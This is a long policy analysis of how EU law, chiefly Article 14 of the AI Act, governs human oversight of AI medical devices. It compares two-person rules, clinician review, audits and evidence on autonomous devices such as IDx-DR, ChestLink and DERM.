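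The Act requires two overseers for biometric identification but not for tumour detection. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) noted that the draft Act gave no reason why two overseers are better than one for biometrics. Recital 73 of the final Act cites the significant consequences of an incorrect match for the person concerned. But a missed cancer also has significant consequences, so this can't be the whole explanation.

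The nature of the task probably explains more. A match is a single kind of output that a trained person can check by comparing two pictures, whereas medical devices produce anything from a lung volume to an insulin dose. Paragraph 5 also makes inaction the default, which usually does little harm at a stadium gate. If software detects a stroke, the patient could lose the use of an arm while waiting for a second doctor. Finally, the rule applies only when the system finds a match. In cancer screening, the same rule would require two doctors to confirm every alarm but nobody to look at the images the software had cleared, which would include any cancers it missed. The legislator may also have relied on device law and doctors' professional duties to fill the gap, although this is not stated in the Act.

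A second checker does not make the process safer in every respect, either. Suppose, for illustration, each person wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and wrongly rejects 5% of correct ones, and their errors are independent. The pattern is general, although these figures are invented.

| Rule | False matches confirmed | Correct matches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 10% | 5% |
| Two people must both confirm | 1% | 9.75% |
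| A majority of three decides | 2.8% | 0.7% |

Requiring two confirmations reduces the number of false alarms that are accepted but nearly doubles the number of correct alarms that are rejected. That is reasonable when the main danger is accusing an innocent person, but in medicine the same rule would discard almost a tenth of the correct cancer alarms. Laux argues that two people are almost always too few to gain accuracy by pooling judgments, and that a rule with that aim should add a third. He suggests the two-person rule makes more sense as protection against an overseer with bad incentives. Real checkers who have all seen the same output will also tend to make the same mistakes, so the gains would be smaller than in the table.

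The paragraph exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person requirement where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Even the Act's model for a minimum can therefore be waived in fields where a false match can lead to arrest or deportation. But waiving it takes a law, and supporters of a minimum for medical devices want the same safeguard, because a manufacturer cannot then lower the requirement by rewriting its instructions.

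A medical equivalent would work best for outputs that are similar to one another, not urgent and hard to reverse once acted on. A recommendation to remove an organ might qualify. Many hospitals already bring major cancer treatment decisions to a panel of specialists, so the rule would change little in practice and would be easy to inspect.

### Should a doctor review every output?

The strongest argument for reviewing every case is that nobody knows in advance which outputs are wrong. An audit of 5% of cases may reveal that a device is failing, but it doesn't help most of the patients already affected. When every case is reviewed, a person considers each patient individually, and the responsible doctor can see the result before acting on it. A universal requirement also prevents manufacturers from arguing that their own device is an exception.

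The World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, comes closest to demanding a common minimum of oversight in its *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025). Under its "Physician-in-the-Loop" principle, a licensed physician "must review" every AI output before it affects a patient's treatment, and has the final say over it. Review by another user, such as a nurse, is not enough. Where a team provides the care, the other professionals should be consulted, but the physician keeps ultimate clinical responsibility.

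Taken literally, this definition would stop a nurse from acting on a sepsis alert until a doctor had seen it, and would rule out an insulin pump that adjusts the dose overnight. The association probably does not intend either result, because it accepts in its preamble that AI may perform independently in specific, well-defined tasks, "always under human accountability". It also wants the required level of explainability to be generally proportional to the clinical risk and to the system's autonomy, which suggests that it expects some systems to have autonomy. The statement does not reconcile these passages with its definition. One way to do so would be to treat review as the rule and independent operation as an exception that somebody has to justify.

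Other medical bodies emphasize authority. The German Medical Association (2026) argues that physicians are responsible for all diagnosis and treatment, and must therefore be in a position to oversee all of it, including the recommendations of machine learning systems. It says they cannot delegate this task, "especially not to AI", so there must always be human oversight. The association demands that the legislation itself contain the duties in Articles 14 and 26, whether or not devices are moved out of the AI Act's main regime. It objects to a proposed clause that would only require the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements "into account", since this would allow them to be weakened. "In a position to oversee" is a weaker demand than "must review", and a doctor who can open any case and change the result arguably meets it.

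CPME, the joint committee of European doctors' associations, calls in *Deployment of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2024) for doctors to remain responsible for the final decision towards the patient and to be free to disagree with an AI system, or decline to use it, without repercussions. The policy opposes deploying AI to replace health professionals. It also says that responsibility for errors arising from AI should lie with the healthcare organisation, potentially together with the developer, so that doctors do not become scapegoats. Without this protection, a hospital could respond to a minimum requirement for review by using the doctor's signature mainly to shift the blame. None of these demands explicitly requires a doctor to check every output, and CPME (2026) has since called for "tailored rules such as human oversight" because image recognition and generative AI behave differently.

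Radiologists, who probably have the most experience with such software, ask for something more specific. Kotter and colleagues want regulations to define the professional role and qualifications of the person overseeing each application, depending on its use. They also call for measures of oversight quality and research into how much mental load a person can handle while still overseeing effectively. They do not ask for review of every output. A joint statement by radiology societies even offers methods to assess whether tools are suitable for "possible autonomous function", according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Global societies issue statement on use of radiology AI*.

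Patient groups have focused on keeping the legal requirement. The European Patients Forum's *EPF's position on the European Commission's proposal for regulations to simplify rules* (2026) lists human oversight among the most critical requirements that device law would lack without the AI Act, and calls for the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to be restored in device law as a priority. In CPME's open letter *The AI Act must keep regulating AI-embedded medical devices* (2026), doctors, hospitals, hospital pharmacists, consumer organisations and a digital rights group defend common safeguards, including human oversight that guards against automation bias. Neither text demands that a clinician see every result.

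A common minimum of oversight therefore has broad support, but the strictest version has much less. Only the World Medical Association's definition requires a doctor to review all outputs, and its preamble qualifies that requirement.

### Does the AI Act already forbid autonomous medical AI?

If the Act required constant supervision of high-risk medical systems, the argument over a common minimum would be settled. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* describes a failure to provide such supervision as illegal. Yet the review also describes five levels of automation in radiology AI and states that radiologists must oversee all of them except the last, total automation. These claims seem hard to reconcile, because a requirement for constant supervision would rule out total automation.

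The wording of Article 14 does not support a ban. Paragraph 1 requires that people *can* effectively oversee a system during use. Paragraph 3 makes the level of autonomy one of the factors that determine the oversight measures, which would be pointless if no autonomy were lawful. Under paragraph 4, overseers must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output, and a person can normally reverse only something that has already taken effect. In paragraph 5, the legislator expressly prohibited action before human confirmation, but only for one kind of system. The European Society of Radiology's *ESR answers to the consultation on AI Act prohibitions* asks for a fuller explanation of the "varying levels of autonomy" in the Act's definition of an AI system, since the phrase will cover both fracture detection tools and considerably more autonomous healthcare systems.

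The stricter reading has some merit. Overseers must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system or to override it, and this ability is of little use if they never learn that the situation has arisen. A device that acted irreversibly, with no alert, record or means of intervention, would very probably fail Article 14. The prostate MRI software in the case study by Shojaei and colleagues is different, because staff can override its decisions and send cases to a radiologist. The Act therefore restricts how a device may act alone, and some devices already issue results that no clinician has reviewed.

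The stricter reading may come partly from data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions such as consent, not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. Laux reports the common criticism that even nominal human involvement may be enough to avoid this rule, which encourages rubber-stamping. Article 14 is broader because it also covers systems that only make recommendations, and it requires oversight to be effective.

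### The Spanish guideline: one method for every system

In a non-binding guideline, Spain's AI supervisory agency has tried to turn Article 14 into a single method for all high-risk systems (AESIA, 2025). The guideline uses two invented examples throughout, a smart insulin pump and a system that proposes welfare payments.

Some parts of the method are the same for every system. A person must always have ultimate responsibility and make the critical decisions, which the guideline calls "human in command". There must be a way to deactivate the system immediately, and a continuity plan for the work it was doing. The system records both the action it proposed and the one the responsible person finally took. A hospital could use that record to find out, for example, that one doctor has never changed a result in two years. Everyone who interacts with the system is trained and then assessed on what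 they have learned.

AESIA also recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether people notice. In the pump example, the system proposes an inappropriate dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to recognise the error, mark it and enter the right dose. The manufacturer must confine this mode to test environments, since a deliberate error in real use could injure someone.

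The guideline leaves the main choice to the deployer: whether to have a human "in the loop", who validates each action before it happens, or "on the loop", who can reverse the system's actions later. For high-risk systems, AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop and does not particularly recommend a human on the loop, because harm to fundamental rights may be difficult to undo. It also concedes that involving a person in every decision is often impossible or undesirable. Where people can exercise less oversight, it calls for more demanding verification and governance.

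Both examples put a human in the loop, but for different reasons. A welfare decision can wait for an official, whereas an insulin dose could endanger the patient as soon as it takes effect. In AESIA's version, a doctor validates or adjusts each dose before the patient refills the pump and administers it. That could work for a device that occasionally proposes a dose, but not for one that adjusts the flow every few minutes. The method gives a plausible answer only because the example assumes a pump that doses infrequently, so the answer still depends on the device's intended purpose.

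Letting the deployer choose the level of oversight also suits medical devices poorly. Article 14 requires the manufacturer to identify the oversight measures before sale, and Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the manufacturer's instructions. A hospital that decided on its own to switch a device from "in the loop" to "on the loop" could be using it outside its intended purpose. The parts of oversight that AESIA fixes for every system would be a reasonable minimum for medical devices, but its advice on the level of autonomy is much less useful.

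### When review becomes a formality

A minimum that requires only a human check could be worse than no minimum at all. People trust an AI system more, at least initially, when told that a human is involved, and Laux points out that this trust is misplaced and potentially harmful if the oversight does not work. For example, a doctor might spend four seconds confirming a result, and the patient might then skip a second opinion because the letter says that a doctor has confirmed it.

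Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, surveyed policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the functions these policies assign to them. According to Laux's summary of his critique, people sometimes rely on algorithms too much and sometimes too little, and they judge the accuracy of predictions poorly. Organisations also tend to introduce an algorithm when it outperforms people at a task, and then ask those people to correct it. Green's conclusion concerns public administration, so it does not prove that a radiologist cannot catch a bad mammogram reading, but it does put the burden of proof on anyone who says that a human check is a safeguard.

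Laux responds by designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail. He borrows the idea from democratic theory, in which citizens have reason to trust the system because elections, courts and the separation of powers are built on distrust of officeholders. He distinguishes overseers who can influence a decision before it is made, such as a doctor using diagnostic software, from those who review or correct it afterwards, such as an auditor. Either may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. For example, the doctor may be tired or short of time, and the auditor may want another contract from the manufacturer.

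Of Laux's six principles, justification matters most for a common minimum of oversight for medical devices. Under this principle, whoever introduces a system should show that its overseers are competent. Laux also supports Green's proposal that public institutions justify each use of an algorithm in writing, with empirical evidence that the proposed oversight works. If there is no such evidence, they should run experiments to produce it, and the principle of transparency would require them to publish the results. The other principles include collective decisions, rights of complaint and appeal, and periodic rotation of auditors. Laux admits that the principles can conflict, since an auditor who must move on every few years has less time to learn how a particular kind of system fails. He did not think the draft Act required empirical tests of oversight, and he wanted technical standards to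 make disclosure of overseers' performance mandatory.

A common minimum of oversight could require evidence that review works without prescribing how to do it. In the skin lesion example, review reduced the number of missed cancers only when reviewers caught more cancers than they wrongly dismissed. A regulator could require every manufacturer that relies on review for this purpose to show that its reviewers meet that condition, with some allowance for the false alarms they rightly dismiss. The company in the example would then need another safeguard when family doctors use the device, but not when dermatologists do. The same rule would apply to every such device, though the resulting oversight would differ.

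This seems the best answer to the objection that a common minimum would be a mere formality. But it gives up the simplest advantage of a minimum, which is that an inspector can establish compliance by asking whether a doctor signed.

### From checklists to experiments

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum place possible compliance tests on a scale from checklists to experiments. Their sample checklist items come almost directly from Article 14. An auditor might confirm that the overseer knows about the tendency to overtrust AI, has had adequate training and has a stop button. Such a check is quick and affordable for a small company, but an overseer could satisfy all three items and still approve every wrong result. Adding items does not solve the problem, because the list has no natural end and could go on to cover the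 overseer's skills or the longest permissible shift.

At the other end of the scale, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. A controlled experiment can also compare designs, for example by giving two groups of radiologists different explanations of the same output. Such studies need people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction. The results may not transfer to another hospital, and it is unclear whether tests must be repeated after a software update or a change of staff. Some requirements also lack a clear right answer. Researchers can establish whether a lesion was malignant, but fairness has several definitions, and no system can satisfy them all.

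Another difficulty is that measuring precisely how often users catch wrong outputs requires many wrong outputs. If a radiologist catches 16 of 20, the observed rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. With 160 out of 200, it narrows to about 74% to 85%. Software that errs in 1% of cases would need around 20,000 ordinary cases to produce 200 errors. Deliberate errors of the kind AESIA recommends would make the study much shorter, but people who meet an error in every tenth case will probably be more alert than they are in routine use.

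Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two approaches by running an experiment when a checklist does not give a clear enough result. A regulator could require the checklist for every medical device, and an experiment whenever the manufacturer relies on human review to control a serious risk. For example, a company that relies on radiologists to notice a device's errors would have to show how often they notice them.

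## The case for devices that act without a clinician's review

Some manufacturers make autonomous devices, whose output takes effect without a clinician first reviewing the case. They can defend this on grounds of safety as well as cost. In the skin lesion example, review by family doctors or lay users increased the number of missed cancers, and review also takes time.

Many users of AI medical devices cannot judge the output. A practice nurse who photographs a diabetic patient's retina has no training in reading the picture, so requiring a review of the result would mean sending it to an ophthalmologist and waiting. Radiology departments have people who could judge the output, but too few. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK has a 30% shortfall of radiologists and that an estimated 330,000 X-rays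 there have waited more than 30 days for a report. A patient with healthy lungs gains little from a radiologist's confirmation five weeks later, and a patient with cancer may be waiting in the same queue.

Three devices with European certification can already act without a clinician's review, in diabetic eye disease, chest X-rays and suspected skin cancer. The evidence for them varies a good deal.

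### IDx-DR: eye screening in primary care

IDx-DR looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Its manufacturer, Digital Diagnostics, has renamed it LumineticsCore, according to the review *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*. A staff member photographs both eyes, and a few minutes later, without anyone at the practice interpreting the images, the software reports whether it has detected more than mild disease. If it has, the patient goes to an eye specialist.

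Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes but no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Existing staff operated the system after four hours' training. Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures and a scan of the retina's layers, which a specialist reading centre graded. The device was therefore judged against a standard based on better images than its own. It detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease whose results the researchers could analyse. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2%, above the preset target of 85%. Its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it correctly cleared, was 90.7%, above the preset target of 82.5%. The researchers' affiliations include IDx, which developed the device.

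The other 25 people would have left without a referral. Few of them were in immediate danger, since the device detected 37 of the 38 patients with sight-threatening retinopathy. US guidelines recommend yearly checks for people with no or mild disease, so most of those the device missed should have another chance to be diagnosed a year later.

A human examiner would not necessarily have done better. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, measured against the same grading standard. They also report that fewer than half of patients with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. If patients who skip examinations are as likely to have the disease as those who attend, a specialist who detects 73% of cases among half of all patients would find about 37% of cases overall. The device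 would match that by examining 42% of patients. That makes a strong case for using it where the alternative is often no examination.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR in 2018 as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, a study of inpatients at a German diabetes centre, notes that it also has the CE mark required for sale in the EU, as a class IIa device. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have deployed it. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) evaluated one of its competitors, their company's AEYE-DS, in three prospective trials with over 1,200 patients.

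### ChestLink: signing off normal chest X-rays

ChestLink reads adult chest X-rays and reports only those in which it confidently finds nothing abnormal. It sends the rest to a radiologist with the suspected findings marked, so it never diagnoses a disease alone. The Lithuanian company Oxipit launched it in 2022 with class IIb certification, and the imaging company Sectra completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026, according to Sectra's *Oxipit* page. The software is still on sale, and Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* recommends it for radiology departments with many chest X-rays, particularly those already using a semi-autonomous version.

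In the main independent test, a retrospective study titled *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues ran the software on X-rays that four Danish hospitals had taken of 1,529 patients in January 2020. Three thoracic radiologists decided which X-rays were abnormal, and the researchers compared the software with the reports that radiologists had written at the time.

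| | ChestLink | Radiologists' original reports |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-rays identified | 1,090 of 1,100 (99.1%) | 779 of 1,078 (72.3%) |
| Critically abnormal X-rays identified | 616 of 617 (99.8%) | 558 of 597 (93.5%) |

The first row probably overstates the software's advantage. The study classified the original reports by their text, so a radiologist who knew the patient's history and left out a harmless old scar may have been counted as missing it. Such omissions are less likely to explain the gap in critical findings.

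The software achieved this sensitivity by being very cautious, clearing only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or 7.8% of the whole sample, so most of the radiologists' work would remain. It would also have signed off the 10 abnormal X-rays it missed, making 10 of its 130 "normal" reports, or one in 13, wrong. Only one of the 10 involved a critical finding, which Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* identifies as a subtle opacity from pneumonia. In this sample, 72% of the X-rays were abnormal, so the proportion of wrong reports should be lower in clinics where most patients are healthy.

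Plesner's later work suggests that this caution is still needed. In a study reported in AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*, radiologists' reports had a sensitivity of 87.2%. When the researchers set an AI tool to a similar sensitivity, it missed more critical findings than the radiologists did. Plesner thought its errors were potentially more severe on average because radiologists consider the patient's clinical situation. A hospital that lowered the threshold to save more time could therefore lose much of the safety advantage.

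European certification does not make autonomous use lawful everywhere. Nash and colleagues explain that UK rules on medical radiation require a human operator to sign the final report, so autonomous reporting of X-rays is currently prohibited there. *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences* describes a compromise that a clinic in Singapore has tried with a different product. Family doctors there may act at once on an X-ray that the software classifies as normal, and a radiologist reports it by the next day. This removes most of the delay for the patient but does not reduce the radiologist's work.

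### DERM: discharging patients with benign skin lesions

DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy) assesses images of skin lesions from adults whom a doctor has urgently referred for suspected skin cancer. It is a class III device, the highest risk class. Hospital teledermatology services, which assess skin conditions remotely from images, use it to move benign lesions out of the urgent queue. Its manufacturer, Skin Analytics, says DERM's certification allows it to discharge patients with benign lesions autonomously. The UK's radiation rules do not apply to DERM because photographs involve no radiation. The UK therefore allows an autonomous class III device but prohibits an autonomous class IIb one, for reasons that have little to do with their relative risks.

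In its draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England, called for more research before the NHS used DERM at all. During the consultation, Skin Analytics pointed to staff shortages. According to the comments NICE published, about a quarter of consultant dermatology posts were vacant, and there had been more than 680,000 urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer in 2023. The final guidance, which NICE last reviewed in March 2026, allows NHS services to use DERM for three years while Skin Analytics gathers more evidence.

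NICE concluded from comparative studies that DERM may identify cancers about as accurately as a dermatologist working remotely or face to face. Autonomous use could also move more harmless lesions out of the urgent queue than teledermatology alone. But it is unclear whether this would free up dermatologists' time, and NICE wants data on referrals, appointments and biopsies. Most of the evidence comes from people with white skin, an important weakness compared with the evidence for IDx-DR, so NICE asks for a healthcare professional to review the results of people with black or brown skin.

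Pharmaphorum's *Skin Analytics' dermatology AI backed for NHS use* reported that, by Skin Analytics' count, DERM had assessed more than 165,000 patients and found more than 15,500 cancers by 2025. The company's *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* says there is no evidence that the software performs worse on black or brown skin, and that only 0.5% of UK skin cancers occur in Black and Asian patients. If the same share applied to DERM's patients, fewer than 80 of those 15,500 cancers would be in these groups. That is too few to establish whether DERM works as well for them, so NICE's extra review seems reasonable. The company describes NICE's safeguards as guidance that hospitals can consider locally, so a patient's protection could depend on which hospital they attend.

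### Where oversight goes when nobody reviews each case

People still need to oversee an autonomous device, but their work is different, and some of it happens before the software gives a result. In IDx-DR, a separate algorithm checks within seconds whether the photographs are in focus, well exposed and show the right part of the retina. If the photographs fail this check, the operator tries again and may have to dilate the patient's pupils, as staff did for almost a quarter of the trial's participants. The system never obtained usable images for 33 of 852 people. Ten of those 33 had more than mild retinopathy, so rejecting poor images is safe only if the practice then refers the patient to someone who can examine the eye.

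Clinicians also still see uncertain and suspicious cases. ChestLink passes on every X-ray it cannot confidently classify as normal, and the semi-autonomous prostate MRI software discussed earlier works in a similar way. IDx-DR's false alarms go to an eye specialist, who can correct them before anyone treats the patient. Referral does not catch cases that a device confidently but wrongly classifies as normal, so some other method has to find them.

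Sampling audits are the most direct method. Radiology departments usually find errors by comparing one radiologist's reading with another's, but Nash and colleagues point out that this doesn't work when no radiologist has read the X-ray. They suggest that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays the software has classified as normal. They consider waiting for incident reports insufficient because staff rarely report problems with medical devices.

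Thorough audits can take up much of the time the device saves. Suppose a department takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year and the software signs off 8.5% of them, as it would have in the Danish sample. The staff want to be 95% confident that the software makes a critical error in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these reports. After *n* checks without a critical error, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/*n*, so they would have to reread about 3,000 of the 8,500 X-rays, more than a third, and find no critical errors. Hospitals could share the work by pooling their audits, although a pooled figure might hide a fault that affects only one hospital's scanner.

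The audits can also help train radiologists. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who see only abnormal X-rays may lose their sense of what normal looks like, and that trainees may never acquire it. They suggest that trainees write second reports on X-rays the software has called normal, which would give the trainees practice and the hospital a check on the software.

Performance can also drift after the device goes into use, for example because the hospital buys new equipment or starts serving an older population. Monitoring can begin with figures that don't require an expert to read any X-rays. If ChestLink usually signs off 8% of X-rays and the figure rises to 15% in the week after a scanner upgrade, somebody should investigate before the next audit. ChestLink has a page with real-time updates and daily summaries of its autonomous reports, according to AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures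 CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI*, which would make such a change visible. Monitoring should also start before the software works alone. *AI Enters the Radiology Department* describes how Oxipit first ran a clinic's own X-rays through the system, then evaluated it in use before letting it report autonomously.

Finally, someone needs the power to withdraw the device. NICE checks each year that Skin Analytics is gathering the promised evidence, and may revise or withdraw its guidance if it isn't. Hospitals can also stop using a device, and under Article 26 they sometimes must. But stopping is hard if the hospital no longer has enough staff to do the work by hand. A department that has stopped recruiting radiologists because the software reports 8,500 X-rays a year will hesitate to switch it off.

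### Does this satisfy Article 14?

Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices, and DERM's use in the NHS is outside EU law, so no court has had to decide whether audits and monitoring can replace review of each case. Since the wording of Article 14 does not ban autonomous devices, the best test is whether people keep the abilities listed in Article 14(4).

A family doctor can disregard IDx-DR's output without being able to read a retina, for example by referring a patient with blurred vision to a specialist even if the device has found nothing. In the workflow that Nash and colleagues propose for chest X-rays, the clinician can ask a radiologist to look at an X-ray that the software has reported on. Audits and daily figures help staff monitor the system for faults. These measures plausibly allow people to monitor, disregard and stop a system.

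Reversing an output is harder, because when DERM discharges a patient, contact with the specialist ends, and often nobody but the patient will see the lesion again. A correction depends on the patient noticing a change and going back to the doctor. A hospital that relied on this would have to tell patients plainly what to look for and how to return. An audit of discharged cases would also have to be quick enough to call people back while treatment could still help.

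An autonomous device could probably satisfy Article 14 if a named team at the hospital receives the audit results, can reopen individual cases and has the authority to stop the device. A log that nobody reads would not be enough. The manufacturer would also need evidence that the audits find errors.

### MAI-DxO and what simulated cases can show

IDx-DR, ChestLink and DERM each perform one narrow task. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which has a much broader one. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), it simulates a panel of clinical experts who decide what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and revise their hypotheses as results arrive.

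Researchers tested Microsoft's AI diagnostic system on 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* and on a set of more typical emergency cases. The system identified the right diagnosis in 83% of the hard cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians were right in 36% of them with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without. On the emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The physicians worked individually, although teams of specialists would normally handle many of the hardest cases.

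These results strengthen the argument that a generalist may be a poor judge of an AI system's diagnosis, since the physicians' own diagnoses were right in 36% of the hard cases and the system's in 83%. But a reviewer sees the system's answer and decides whether to accept it, and recognising a wrong diagnosis is often easier than finding the right one. For review to improve on 83%, physicians would have to correct the system's errors at about five times the rate at which they changed its correct answers to wrong ones. The study measured neither rate, because it compared the system with physicians working separately.

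Simulations could measure both. An accuracy of 83% on the 304 hard cases means about 52 wrong diagnoses, which researchers could show to physicians along with the correct ones without putting any patient at risk. The simulation could not show how the same physicians would behave on a busy ward, or whether patients would be better off. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital, in which researchers will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. That would test the diagnoses more realistically, but it would not test physicians' review of them.

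epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises further evidence of accuracy from a study in *Science*, in which OpenAI's older o1 model outperformed physicians on tasks that included real emergency cases. The summary advises clinicians to use such models as a second opinion until prospective studies have validated them.

### Objections and replies

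A software fault can repeat the same mistake wherever the software runs, so it can affect more patients than a tired radiologist working one shift in one hospital. The evidence on rare failures is also thin. In the Danish study, one of ChestLink's 130 "normal" reports would have missed a critical finding. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 0.02% to 4.2%, so 10,000 automatic reports might contain anywhere from 2 to more than 400 critical errors. Oxipit reported no clinically relevant errors in pilots with more than 500,000 X-rays, but this is the company's own count.

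Supporters can reply that people also make mistakes at scale, though less visibly. The radiologists' reports in the same study missed 39 of 597 critically abnormal X-rays. Once someone finds a software fault, the manufacturer can correct it for every hospital, whereas radiologists' fatigue can't be corrected that way. This is a good reply as long as someone is looking for faults, so it depends on the audits.

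The instructions for radiology AI typically make the healthcare professional responsible for every decision. Nash and colleagues find it hard to see how this could apply when no professional has seen the case, and they note disagreement over whether the manufacturer or the hospital should be liable instead. The manufacturer of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls innovative but exceptional. It would make sense for other manufacturers to do the same, because a company that pays for its device's errors has a reason to set a cautious threshold.

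In a survey by the Royal College of Radiologists that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported the use of AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI. Developers cannot dismiss this by pointing to accuracy, since patients may want someone who can answer their questions and take responsibility. But people's general views on autonomous AI do not show whether they would choose an automatic report today over a radiologist's report in five weeks. Nash and colleagues propose labelling automatic reports and letting patients opt out, which UK data protection law may already require. This respects both preferences, provided that patients who opt out do not wait so long that they have no real choice.

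**Performance outside the trial population.** A version of IDx-DR almost identical to the one in the primary care trial had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, ten percentage points higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the trial's stricter reference standard and to photographs taken by ordinary clinic staff. A Dutch study cited in *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* found a sensitivity between 79% and 91%, depending on how experts graded the disease. Every medical test has some uncertainty of this kind, but when an autonomous device is used on patients unlike those in its trial, no clinician is there to notice. Hospitals can limit the risk by testing the software on their own patients first and by sending patients from groups on which there is little data to a clinician, as NICE recommends for DERM.

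Autonomous devices can also miss diseases they were not designed to find. In the IDx-DR trial, 11 participants had a feature of the optic nerve that can indicate glaucoma, and the software referred only 5 of them. A specialist examining the eye might have noticed it in the other 6. Nash and colleagues point out that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may still need a CT scan after a normal chest X-ray. The doctor who ordered the X-ray has to make that decision even if software wrote the report.

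## What a device's risk class decides

A device's risk class largely decides whether Article 14 applies, but it is a much weaker guide to who should check which outputs. IDx-DR, ChestLink and DERM can all clear a patient without a clinician reviewing the case, yet they fall into classes IIa, IIb and III respectively.

### Which devices Article 14 covers

The MDR has four classes for medical devices (I, IIa, IIb and III), and the IVDR has four for tests on samples (A to D). The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a plan to simplify both regulations, describes class I as low risk, IIa as low to medium, IIb as medium to high and III as high. The AI Act's high-risk test in Article 6(1) depends instead on whether a device needs assessment by a notified body, as every device from class IIa upwards does. An AI device in class IIa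 is therefore "high-risk" under the AI Act, even though device law ranks it as low to medium risk.

The MDCG shows how this works in its joint FAQ, with a table that it calls non-exhaustive:

| Device | Must a notified body assess it? | High-risk under Article 6(1)? |
|---|---|---|
| MDR class I, in general | No | No |
| MDR class I, if sterile, measuring or a reusable surgical instrument | Yes | Yes |
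| MDR class IIa, IIb or III | Yes | Yes |
| Products without a medical purpose that the MDR also covers (Annex XVI) | Yes | Yes |
| IVDR class A, not sterile | No | No |
| IVDR class A, sterile | Yes | Yes |
| IVDR class B, C or D | Yes | Yes |
| In-house devices that a health institution makes and uses itself | No | No |

This creates a sharp threshold. A company that sells a model to predict sepsis must meet Article 14 in full. If a hospital's own data team builds the same model for its wards and meets the conditions for in-house devices, Article 14 does not apply by this route, although the nurses are just as likely to miss an error. Above the threshold, Article 14 is worded the same for class IIa and class III devices. Below it, manufacturers of class I devices must still address use errors and lay users under Annex I of the MDR. But they do not have to provide the five abilities in Article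 14(4), and hospitals have no duty under Article 26 to assign a competent overseer.

Article 14 can also apply through Annex III of the AI Act, which lists uses that are high-risk whatever the product's class, including the triage of emergency patients. An in-house model that ranks patients in an emergency department could therefore be high-risk. However, Taylor Wessing explains that under the 2026 amendments, AI features that only assist users or optimise performance are no longer high-risk merely because they are built into a device, unless their failure would endanger health or safety.

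A device's risk class affects its category under the AI Act, but the MDCG confirms that high-risk status under the Act does not move a device into a higher class. Shaverdov, Volkwein and Grau (2026) point out in *AI based medical devices* that using machine learning does not by itself make a device high-risk, because the intended purpose is decisive.

### How Rules 11 and 22 classify software

Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the MDR is the main classification rule for software. Software that provides information used for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health. Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes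 could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I, but the law firm Gleiss Lutz notes that virtually no medical device software remains in that class.

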